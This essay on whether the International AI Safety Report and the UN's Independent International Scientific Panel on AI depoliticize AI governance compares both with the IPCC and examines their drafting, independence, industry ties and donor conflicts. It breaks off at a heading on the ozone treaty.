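# Do international scientific assessments of AI risk turn political choices into expert questions?

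## Scientific assessments, the IPCC and the meaning of depoliticization

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research on a question for people who must decide. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first in 1990. Two international bodies now assess the risks of artificial intelligence. One is the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The UN General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's 40 members. Supporters of assessments want governments to argue from a shared account of the facts. Some scholars of the IPCC worry that expert reports can turn disagreements about what a society should want into questions that only experts seem entitled to answer. Political scientists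 call this depoliticization, which means presenting or handling a collective choice as though it were not open to political dispute.

### Facts and values in one decision

One question is whether a company that has trained a powerful AI model should be free to publish its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Research can answer part of this. Researchers can study how often people use downloaded models to commit fraud or break into computers, and how much of that those people would have managed with other tools. They can test whether a user of modest skill can remove the developer's safeguards. They can also study how many researchers and small firms depend on free models, and what those groups would do without them.

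Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a certain model would lead to 500 extra cases of serious fraud a year and spare 10,000 small firms the price of a commercial service. They could still disagree about whether to publish it. One person may think that a small saving for many firms can never make up for ruin in a few hundred households. Another may think it can, or that the state has no business deciding what software people run. These are value judgements about what matters and how much, and evidence alone cannot settle them.

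A factual question is still factual when its answer is uncertain. Perhaps nobody knows today how often criminals use downloaded models, but the question has an answer, and better data would bring people closer to it. Even if every voter ranked the prevention of fraud above the savings of small firms, that ranking would still be a value judgement, and voters could change their minds about it without any new evidence.

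Ordinary words often combine a factual estimate with a value judgment. Anyone who calls a model "too dangerous to publish" is both estimating what people will do with it and judging how much harm is too much. The word "dangerous" has the same double meaning in the UN climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and IPCC authors and government reviewers have argued over it for years.

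### Research, assessment and advice

Researchers might download a model, remove its safeguards and measure how much it helps novices plan a cyberattack. Assessors instead collect other people's studies, judge the quality of each, and report what the evidence as a whole supports, how firmly, and where experts disagree. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025), which draws on interviews with nine IPCC contributors, calls the result second-order knowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. Advisers go further than both researchers and assessors and recommend an action, for instance that governments should license the publication of model weights.

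Second-order work still takes judgement. Under IPCC guidance, authors weigh the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts, then assign a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Where the data allow, they add a likelihood term, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Jessica O'Reilly, reviewing this system in *Part IV* of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) edited volume on the IPCC, notes that authors can rate their confidence even where evidence is thin, if the existing studies mostly agree. She also notes that assessment itself introduces uncertainty, which the IPCC generally does not report, because the result depends partly on which group of people does the judging.

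Assessment is harder to separate from advice than from research, because much of what governments want to know is conditional. A statement such as "If you want to keep this kind of fraud below a certain level, these measures would probably do it" belongs in an assessment, but telling governments that they should want to keep it below that level is advice, or politics. A hurried reader may miss the "if" and take the conditional statement as advice.

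### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its original task was closer to advice than its present one. In December of that year the UN General Assembly, in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), endorsed the panel and asked for a review "and recommendations", through the panel, on matters that included response strategies and the elements of a possible climate treaty. Martin Mahony writes in another chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's volume that, during the first round of reports, one of the panel's working groups became a place for debating policy alternatives. By his account, several developing countries were uneasy about this because experts from richer countries outnumbered theirs, and the treaty negotiations went to a separate committee in 1990. After that, the IPCC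 described itself more firmly as a scientific body.

This history produced the rule that IPCC reports should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they inform decisions without recommending any. Under the panel's governing principles (IPCC, 1998), which it has amended several times, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". An assessment of model weights under the same rule could compare the likely effects of licensing, legal liability for developers and free publication, but could not recommend that governments choose licensing.

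The panel currently consists of 195 governments, which take the main decisions in plenary sessions and elect a bureau of scientists to guide the work. It does no research of its own (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, and thousands more review the drafts. The authors form three working groups, which cover the physical science of the climate, the impacts of climate change and how people might adapt, and mitigation (ways to limit the change). A full assessment report normally has a part from each group plus a synthesis. The panel has completed six assessment reports and began its seventh cycle in July 2023.

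Governments return at the end to approve the summary for policymakers, the short version of each part. Delegates go through its wording line by line, usually for about a week, until no participating government objects. The scientists who drafted it are in the room, and any change has to stay consistent with the long report underneath. Governments accept the long report as a whole rather than line by line, which signifies, according to a second fact sheet from the IPCC (2024), that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced. If consensus proves impossible, the principles provide for explaining the differing views and recording them on request. The procedure is meant to give governments ownership of the text, since a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to reject the same sentence in treaty talks. It also means that scientists and diplomats negotiate the IPCC's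 most official text together.

### Depoliticization

Whether an issue has been depoliticized depends on what counts as politics. *Why We Hate Politics*, by the political scientist Colin Hay (2007), treats politics as a response to the need of complex societies for collective and binding decisions. Leighton's review, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, quotes a fuller definition: "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". By this definition, an issue is political only if people really have a choice and the choice concerns them together. Someone who persuades a society that it has no choice, or that the choice is a private one, therefore takes the issue out of politics without winning the argument about it.

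Much of the modern literature on depoliticization began with economic policy in Britain. According to Wamsley's *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (2024), policymakers protect governments from the consequences of unpopular measures by handing authority to bodies that are less visible and less accountable to voters. An independent central bank is the usual example. Burnham's *Depoliticisation* (2015) argues that this can paradoxically leave ministers with more political control, because they have distanced themselves from the contested character of the decision.

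Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, grouped politicians' methods into three tactics, each of which could plausibly apply to the release of model weights. A government can move the decision to another institution, such as a licensing agency, so that a minister can say the agency decided if a release goes wrong. It can bind itself by a rule. For example, the law might ban publication of any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, leaving officials only to measure it. Or it can shape people's preferences, for example by repeating that foreign developers will publish equally strong models whatever one country does, until most voters think a ban is foolish. The computing threshold is perhaps the most instructive case for scientific assessments, because somebody has to decide how much risk justifies a ban, and expressing that decision as a number makes it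 look like a technical matter.

Hay's own model places issues in government, the wider public sphere, private life, or a realm of necessity in which nobody can do anything about them. An issue becomes more political as it moves from necessity towards government and less political as it moves back. For example, the release of model weights is in the governmental realm while a parliament debates a bill on it. If the bill lapses and only campaigners and journalists keep arguing, the issue moves to the public sphere. If they lose interest too and each company decides for itself, it becomes private. It reaches the realm of necessity when people talk about open release as something beyond anyone's control.

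Wood and Flinders later named the three downward steps. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood's summary of their joint 2014 article, defines governmental depoliticization as the transfer of decisions from ministers to technocrats or arm's-length bodies, which would cover the licensing agency. Societal depoliticization happens when the media, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue, so that model releases go on without public argument. Discursive depoliticization means presenting an issue as fate, or discussing it as though only one policy existed. This last category includes more than talk of inevitability, because a country could debate model weights on television every night and still depoliticize the question if every speaker assumed that publication must stop and disagreed only about how to stop it.

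The three kinds of depoliticization can occur separately. Wood mentions fertility treatment as an issue that governments keep at arm's length while the public still argues about its ethics. Saying that a report has depoliticized AI is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which kind is meant.

Judging by the definitions, I think the discursive form of depoliticization matters most for scientific assessments. Their authors have no power to make decisions or give orders, so they cannot take over a decision from a minister as a licensing agency can.

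Scientific assessments can cover means at such length, and goals so briefly, that readers take the goals as given. Toplišek's *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* quotes the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, who wrote as early as 1962 that politics had turned into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none".

Toplišek also objects that Hay's model maps the movement of issues without explaining it. Tracking the release question from parliament to boardroom would not show who pushed it there or who gained. The objection seems right: the vocabulary helps to describe a change, but finding the cause takes separate evidence about interests and power.

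Calling something depoliticization is not necessarily a criticism. Flinders and Buller note that the World Bank and the United Nations have promoted depoliticization as a way for developing countries to strengthen the state and win market confidence. Leighton, who is much more critical of it, argues in a discussion of the Bank of England's independence that a government can give power away either to close a subject or to let more people deliberate about it. A government could commission an expert report for either purpose.

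### The linear model

The linear model, the belief that science first settles the facts and policy then follows from them, is the usual explanation of how a report that recommends nothing could settle a political question. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) volume, argue that this belief is an important part of how the IPCC sees itself. It supports a history that they consider far too simple, in which the first IPCC report led to the 1992 climate convention, the second to the Kyoto Protocol, and so on up to the fifth and the Paris Agreement. Many things besides knowledge influence climate policy, and governments are involved in the reports from the start, so the influence runs in both directions.

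The model also has a logical gap. Suppose an assessment establishes that publishing model weights makes cyberattacks more frequent, and a minister concludes that the law should forbid publication. That conclusion needs another premise, that preventing those attacks matters more than the benefits of publication. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the finding, understand the science equally well, and conclude that the state should pay for better defences at hospitals and banks and leave developers alone.

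The linear model hides the extra premise, so the second person appears to be denying the evidence. Opponents of a policy then have a reason to attack the findings even when they really object to the goal, because no one treats any other part of the argument as open to dispute. Governments that would rather not act have a reason to ask for more research. Since the linear model is a belief about how science and policy relate, readers can apply it to an assessment even if its authors reject it completely.

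### Intention and effect

The claim that assessments depoliticize AI risk can therefore mean two things. It can mean that an assessment's authors, or the governments that commission it, intend to take the subject out of political contest. Evidence for that would come from mandates, drafting records and participants' statements about their purpose. Or it can mean that the subject leaves political contest once the report is out, whatever anyone intended. To test that, one could check, for instance, whether legislators then stop discussing certain options, or whether ministers cite the experts instead of giving their own reasons.

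Depoliticization can happen without anyone intending it. Flinders and Buller describe tactics that politicians use deliberately, but Wood wants the concept to also cover journalists, interest groups and ordinary people, few of whom plan to depoliticize anything. Mahony reports that critics consider the IPCC unavoidably prescriptive in tacit and unintentional ways. One of his examples is burning plants as fuel and storing the carbon underground. Modellers included this technique in their scenarios, and some governments later treated it as a serious policy option although nobody had proved it at scale. Deliberate attempts to depoliticize an issue can also fail. A government may commission a report to calm a controversy and find that publishing it gives every faction new material.

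Who is responsible for depoliticizing an issue can be unclear. If a minister cites an assessment in parliament and declares the matter closed, the minister has depoliticized it, and the authors may have written nothing that supports doing so. But they may have made it easy by leaving the value judgements unstated. Depoliticization also has to be judged over time. Hay's *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice* (2014) defends the older literature on the ground that it can already capture the interplay between depoliticizing tendencies and the counter-tendencies that make issues political again. The amount of political debate in the month after a report appears is therefore weak evidence of whether the report depoliticized the issue.

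## How the two AI assessments are written, and how independent they are

The people who write an assessment choose which studies to rely on, how firmly to word a finding and which disagreements to mention. In the IPCC, governments help make many of these choices. Governments created both the Safety Report and the UN Panel and pay for much of the work, but they have far less say over the text than they do in the IPCC.

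### The Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, to chair it. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied the secretariat. The report was meant to summarise evidence and leave policy recommendations to others.

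An interim version came out in May 2024, a few days before the next summit, in Seoul. It covered only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel with one member nominated by each of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It had 100 contributors, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had also nominated an adviser.

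The writers stopped work on the 2025 edition in early December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them. Because the field was moving faster than the report, the team published two short "key updates" in the autumn of 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, before the summit in New Delhi. It had advisers from 29 countries and the same international organisations, and more than 100 contributors in all.

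The government nominees advise and comment on drafts, but a separate team of researchers writes the chapters. Senior academics, companies and civil-society groups also comment. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an independent writer's essay on Bengio's overlapping appointments, says the Chair had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. No government approves the wording. The interim version and both full editions state that the experts, led by the Chair, collectively had full discretion over the content.

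"Collectively" still allows one person a good deal of influence. The Chair picks the writers, while nominees can argue against a sentence but can't veto it. This is partly practical, because a hundred people cannot draft a text together and somebody has to end the debate. But it makes the independence of the Safety Report depend heavily on who the Chair is and on how the British government chose and supported that person.

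Disagreement appears in the running text, usually without names. For example, the 2025 edition discusses loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It reports that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. A minister who reads this learns that the experts are divided and roughly why, but not how many hold each view. A count would help only a little, because the contributors were not chosen as a representative sample of the field.

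### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a longer diplomatic history. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its final report the next year proposed a permanent scientific panel and a global forum on AI governance. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, created the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum where the Panel presents its annual report. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

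Under the resolution, 40 experts serve in their personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Members must also disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*.

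Anyone could apply. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, although the *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people from any one country, after giving due consideration to nominations from governments.

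In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which regarded the Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's representative regretted that anyone had called a vote. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

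The resolution says little about how the Panel should work. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the Panel's rules and then apply them. In the IPCC, the plenary of governments decides such matters, including conflicts of interest and the approval of reports.

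The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* only four months after its first meeting, so that the first Global Dialogue could discuss it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on substance and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office.

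In its account of this process, the Panel mentions no review of the draft by outside experts and describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation later. Thousands of people review the drafts of an IPCC report. The comparison is a little unfair because the Panel had only a few months, but it matters to anyone who wants to treat the two kinds of report as equally solid. The Panel may also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, and Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. The first brief, on AI agents and loss of control, came out on 21 September 2026. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York, scheduled for May 2027 according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

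### "Broad consensus"

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. In a notice at the front of the Preliminary Report, it addresses disagreement among its own members, saying that the report reflects a "broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It adds that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

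A broad-consensus rule lets the group keep a finding that nearly every member accepts. If all 40 members had to accept every sentence, any one of them could block a warning or a reassurance, and the report would probably shrink to claims that nobody objects to. The rule also lets members sign the report without having to defend a passage on, say, crop yields or child safety that is far from their own expertise.

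The notice applies equally to every sentence. If all 40 members accepted one sentence about publishing model weights and 14 privately thought another was wrong, both would carry the same notice. A government could then cite the whole Panel in support of the disputed sentence, or dismiss the unanimous one by pointing out that members did not have to agree with everything. The Panel has not published its threshold for broad consensus.

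A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, made a similar complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argued that the report smooths over disagreements the Panel exists to document. They want it to set out competing scientific positions with the basis for each, use graded language for confidence, and explain how it handles minority views. They quote the notice as stating that no member endorses every point, which is slightly wrong, because the notice only says that members don't have to. As far as outsiders can tell, 35 members may agree with the entire report. The wide gap between these two readings tends to support the researchers' request for a published method.

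### Comparison with the IPCC

The table sets the two AI bodies beside the IPCC.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments agree the outline of each report; scientists draft it | Governments at Bletchley set the broad task; the Chair has authority over scope | The General Assembly set the broad subject; the Panel chooses topics within it |
| Who appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; the elected scientific bureau selects them | Britain chose the Chair, who selects writers and senior advisers; governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
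| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and accept the long report as a whole | The experts, led by the Chair; no government approval | The Panel's members, by broad consensus; no approval by governments or the UN |
| How often it reports | A full cycle takes six to seven years | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in between | Every year, with thematic briefs in between |
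| How dissent appears | Authors rate the level of agreement among experts; governments' differing views can go on record at their request | The text describes what "some experts" think, usually without names or numbers | A general notice that members need not endorse every point; Tucker and colleagues find disagreement smoothed over |

The largest difference from the IPCC is who approves the text. Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in an IPCC summary, but it is slow. Both AI bodies gave up that stake for speed, which seems sensible for a subject where a seven-year-old report would be useless. But somebody still has to decide what the report covers and which findings go in its summary, and those decisions can involve value judgements. In the AI bodies, a group of experts makes most of these decisions alone, whereas the delegates who make them in an IPCC plenary at least answer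 to governments.

A government can also disown a report more easily if it never approved the text. It can praise an AI report that helps its case and dismiss an unhelpful one as the opinion of some professors. Ministers who want an expert report to settle an argument may therefore find an IPCC summary more useful, since rival governments have already agreed to its wording.

### Independence from governments and the UN

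Tucker and colleagues considered it unclear whether governments filter what the Panel publishes, but on paper they do not. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the disclaimer in the Preliminary Report gives the Panel full discretion over content. Members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

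Governments disagreed about how independent of them the Panel should be. Oweke recalls that in the negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a channel through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed the channel. A developing country could reasonably have felt that a panel without government oversight would follow the interests of the countries where AI research is strongest. Several developing countries had a similar worry about the IPCC in its first years.

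Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money. According to Oweke, they did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI. The result is a compromise at best. Staff from several agencies take part, but Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads that office, coordinates the secretariat, and the office also helped to review the candidates for membership. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a formal barrier between the secretariat and the scientific work, because the office has its own policy mandate.

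Members who serve in a personal capacity can still have ties to a state. Yutaka Matsuo, a member from Japan, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov, a member from Russia, chairs the Russian National AI Ethics Commission. Such members can be honest and still know what their government would like to read. Delegates in an IPCC plenary state openly which government they speak for, so the other participants can at least allow for that when judging what they say.

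### Members who work for AI companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists their posts. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI and healthcare research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a professor at Stanford.

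The count depends on which company ties are included. Neznamov is also a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models, and Román Orús of Spain is a co-founder of the AI and quantum computing firm Multiverse Computing, which brings the count to six. Several academics on the list have founded companies, and Jian Wang, now director of a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud. None of these short biographies covers shares, consulting fees or research grants, which could matter as much as a salary. A professor whose laboratory is funded by a company may have more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an employee with a secure job in another part of that company.

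One good reason to include people from industry is that companies train nearly all of the most capable models and know things about them that outsiders do not. In May 2025, while governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and creating a separate advisory council for companies. The United Nations University (2025), comparing the Panel with the IPCC and similar bodies, also advised using private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest.

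Suppose the Panel had to assess whether publishing model weights makes fraud more common. Meta has published the weights of many of its Llama models, so a Meta employee on the Panel would have an obvious interest in the answer. The same employee might also know more than any other member about how people misuse such models. If the employee stepped aside, or recused themselves, the Panel would avoid the conflict of interest but lose that knowledge. Alternatively, the Panel could let the employee give evidence while others write the passage. Readers can trust either arrangement only if the Panel publishes the rule and shows that it follows it.

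Industry can also influence a report through its sources. The Panel warns about companies' safety assessments of their own systems. Yet, as Tucker and colleagues object, many of the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They mention the estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. "Close to developers" is a loose category, and outside evaluators usually need a company's cooperation to test its newest models, so a report that excluded all such evidence would have little to draw on. But their demand that the Panel explain how it adjusts for a result's source is reasonable. It also applies to the Safety Report, which draws on the same literature.

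### Donors and declarations of interest

The Preliminary Report thanks its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not state the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, or any conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, and they do not doubt the members' integrity. But they find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms should depend on three rich governments and a fortune from the technology sector.

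The article's own disclosures show how closely connected this field is. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the article, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published it, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

Panel members have to declare to the UN all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl writes that the UN assessed these declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where it considered them necessary. Kahl presents the Panel as a good example. This is compatible with the critics' position, which is that the declarations should be published.

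According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC is the usual model for the UN Panel, and like the Panel it does not publish its authors' declarations. It keeps them confidential, but it has known rules and a standing committee that reviews the declarations and applies the rules. Such a committee seems the most urgent thing for the Panel to copy. Publishing the declarations would go further, and there is a case for it, since far more money is at stake for a handful of identifiable companies in AI than in most fields of climate science.

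Tucker and colleagues ask for a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, as well as public declarations. They also want governments to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can trace an output to a particular donor. They note that these changes are up to the member states and the UN secretariat, but that the Panel could decide on its own to publish its methods and records of its deliberations.

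The dispute sharpened on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's first thematic brief, when the British news site Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Its headline refers to ties between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts". An institution that acknowledges a conflict may mean that a member declared an interest and it was handled properly, or that the institution missed one. A tie to someone who once financed a company is also weaker than a stake in the company, and its importance depends on who received what, when, and whether it affected the Panel's work.

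One of the Panel's four named donors, the Omidyar Network Fund, may have had a financial interest in a company whose models the Panel assesses. *Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest Allegations*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, states that the Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The fund would have had an interest in Anthropic too if it shares its finances with the network. That would not show that the fund influenced the report, but the report should disclose the interest next to the donor's name.

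### One chair for both bodies

Questions about money and interests arise for the Safety Report too. In April 2025, Kahl reports, the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, without inviting other bids. The first reason it gave was Mila's unique relationship with Bengio as Chair. This made practical sense, because the report needed researchers and writers who answered to the Chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the assessment of possible conflicts of interest that British law required. When asked in the House of Lords about releasing it, in full or in summary, a minister answered that the law only requires officials to confirm that they have made one.

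Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute runs. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and co-leads, won a grant of up to £697,756 from that fund for a project that Bengio directs. The government says the board has no role in choosing which projects get money. When a member of the Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared, and whether any had stepped aside, the published answer did not address the question. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and nobody has to show that they considered how the roles combine.

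A minister who cites the Safety Report and the UN Panel as two independent bodies that reached similar conclusions about loss of control gives their agreement too much weight. Bengio led the writing of both, as Chair of the Safety Report and co-chair of the UN Panel, and the two groups review much of the same research. The UN text is hardly a copy of the Safety Report, since Ressa and 38 other members share responsibility for it.

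## The case for assessments: shared facts make political choice possible

People who defend the two AI assessments seldom use the word depoliticization, but they answer the charge by pointing out that a few companies already make many of the most important choices about AI, using evidence that hardly anyone else can see. They argue that an expert report sent to every government lets more people join the debate.

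At the UN, the main advocates of this view are António Guterres, Amandeep Singh Gill and the Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa. Before the Panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out the view more fully in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, which presents ideas from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with researchers at Oxford. They concede that a shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation between countries, but they consider it a precondition and cite climate change, biodiversity and radiation as fields where progress depended on it.

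### Unequal access to evidence

The argument starts from unequal access to evidence. Pouget and colleagues write that nobody systematically collects or publishes information about what current AI systems can do, and that companies guard much of it for commercial reasons. At the United Nations briefing that launched the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, Ressa likewise said that developers can watch their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else gets "what they choose to share". Some developers now hold back their most powerful models, but each sets its own threshold for doing so, and no outsider verifies it. Ressa said the private sector built 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. American institutions produced 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

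Most governments cannot make up for this by running their own tests. Britain can, because its AI Security Institute examines leading models before and after release. By August 2024, only ten countries and the European Union had committed to setting up such an institute. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records several delegates describing the problem at a General Assembly session on 19 June 2026. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Nepal's delegate said that Nepal keeps inheriting systems without any international mechanism to assess their standards, and Morocco's delegate said that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Ressa told the same session that poorer countries know this dependence best, because they rely on AI that others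 built and that they can neither examine nor control.

A government that cannot check a claim is in a poor position to contest it. Suppose a developer tells a small country's finance ministry that the safeguards in its downloadable model stop nearly all attempts at fraud. Without a laboratory, the ministry can only guess whether this is true, and in a negotiation its doubts will count for little against the company's test results. It can still say that it cares more about household savings than about cheap software, since that requires no laboratory. So a government without evidence keeps some voice, but it loses the ability to answer the factual claims that others use to defend their own priorities. That is a large loss in AI policy, because so much of the debate consists of such claims.

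Now suppose an assessment reviews a dozen independent studies and reports that a user of modest skill can remove those safeguards in an afternoon. The ministry, an opposition politician or a journalist can put that finding to the company. Guterres had this in mind when the General Assembly appointed the Panel. He promised in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the Panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

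An assessment can also show people what they are disagreeing about. At the July launch, Bengio said that economists who reach different conclusions about AI and jobs typically have different pictures of how capable AI will be in a few years. A government that knows this can see that part of its dispute over labour policy is about a forecast. It can then ask which policies would be tolerable under several forecasts, as Bengio recommends to decision-makers under such uncertainty. Bengio also rejected the idea that the course of AI is fixed. He told reporters that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that societies can change the rules under which companies develop it. In Hay's terms, that moves AI out of the realm of necessity. An assessment that describes several possible futures gives people options to choose between, unlike a company that describes one future as inevitable.

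An assessment can narrow the gap between governments with many experts and governments with few, because both receive the same review of the research. It does much less about the gap between governments and companies, since the assessors also depend on what companies disclose. Gill was too generous in the United Nations (2026) press release when he called the Preliminary Report's account of AI's uneven benefits "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", because the Panel reviews studies and does not inspect systems. Pouget and colleagues saw the same limit in the interim Safety Report, whose writers used only published sources and had no way to take in proprietary data. They proposed that a trusted intermediary, perhaps a national AI safety institute, collect data from companies and remove the sensitive parts before passing the rest on. Ressa made a similar proposal in July, asking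 for access for official statisticians and independent evaluators on terms that protect users' privacy.

There is also little evidence about the countries that are supposed to benefit most. Indonesia's delegate noted in June how little AI research comes from developing countries, and Morocco's said that there is hardly any data for some countries. The Group of 77 (2025), speaking with China in the negotiations that February, wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies to fill such gaps, but the General Assembly limited it to existing research. Delegates from poor countries therefore get the same report as everyone else, but much of it may describe other countries' economies.

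### Epistemic communities

Governments could all read the same report and still pursue the interests they already had. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, developed the best-known theory of how expert knowledge can change what governments see as their interests. In a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise. Their members share beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, values that give them reasons to act, and a policy project.

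When a problem is new and technical, officials often cannot tell how it will affect their own country, so they ask people who seem to understand it. These experts trace causes to effects to show officials what is at stake. For example, officials in a farming country may have no opinion about the coolant in foreign refrigerators until someone explains that it thins the ozone layer and that more ultraviolet light damages crops. Some of the experts take jobs in ministries and international agencies, where their understanding of the problem becomes routine. If their network has members in many countries, those countries' governments receive compatible advice and may develop compatible goals.

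Haas's argument supports the case for assessments up to a point. Even a selfish state has to find out what is good for it, which is a reason to think that knowledge matters to states. But the experts Haas describes share values and work inside governments to get the policies they want. The UN Panel's 40 members were chosen for their variety and are not allowed to make recommendations. If epistemic communities do change policy, they could do so through advocacy rather than reports.

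### The ozone treaty

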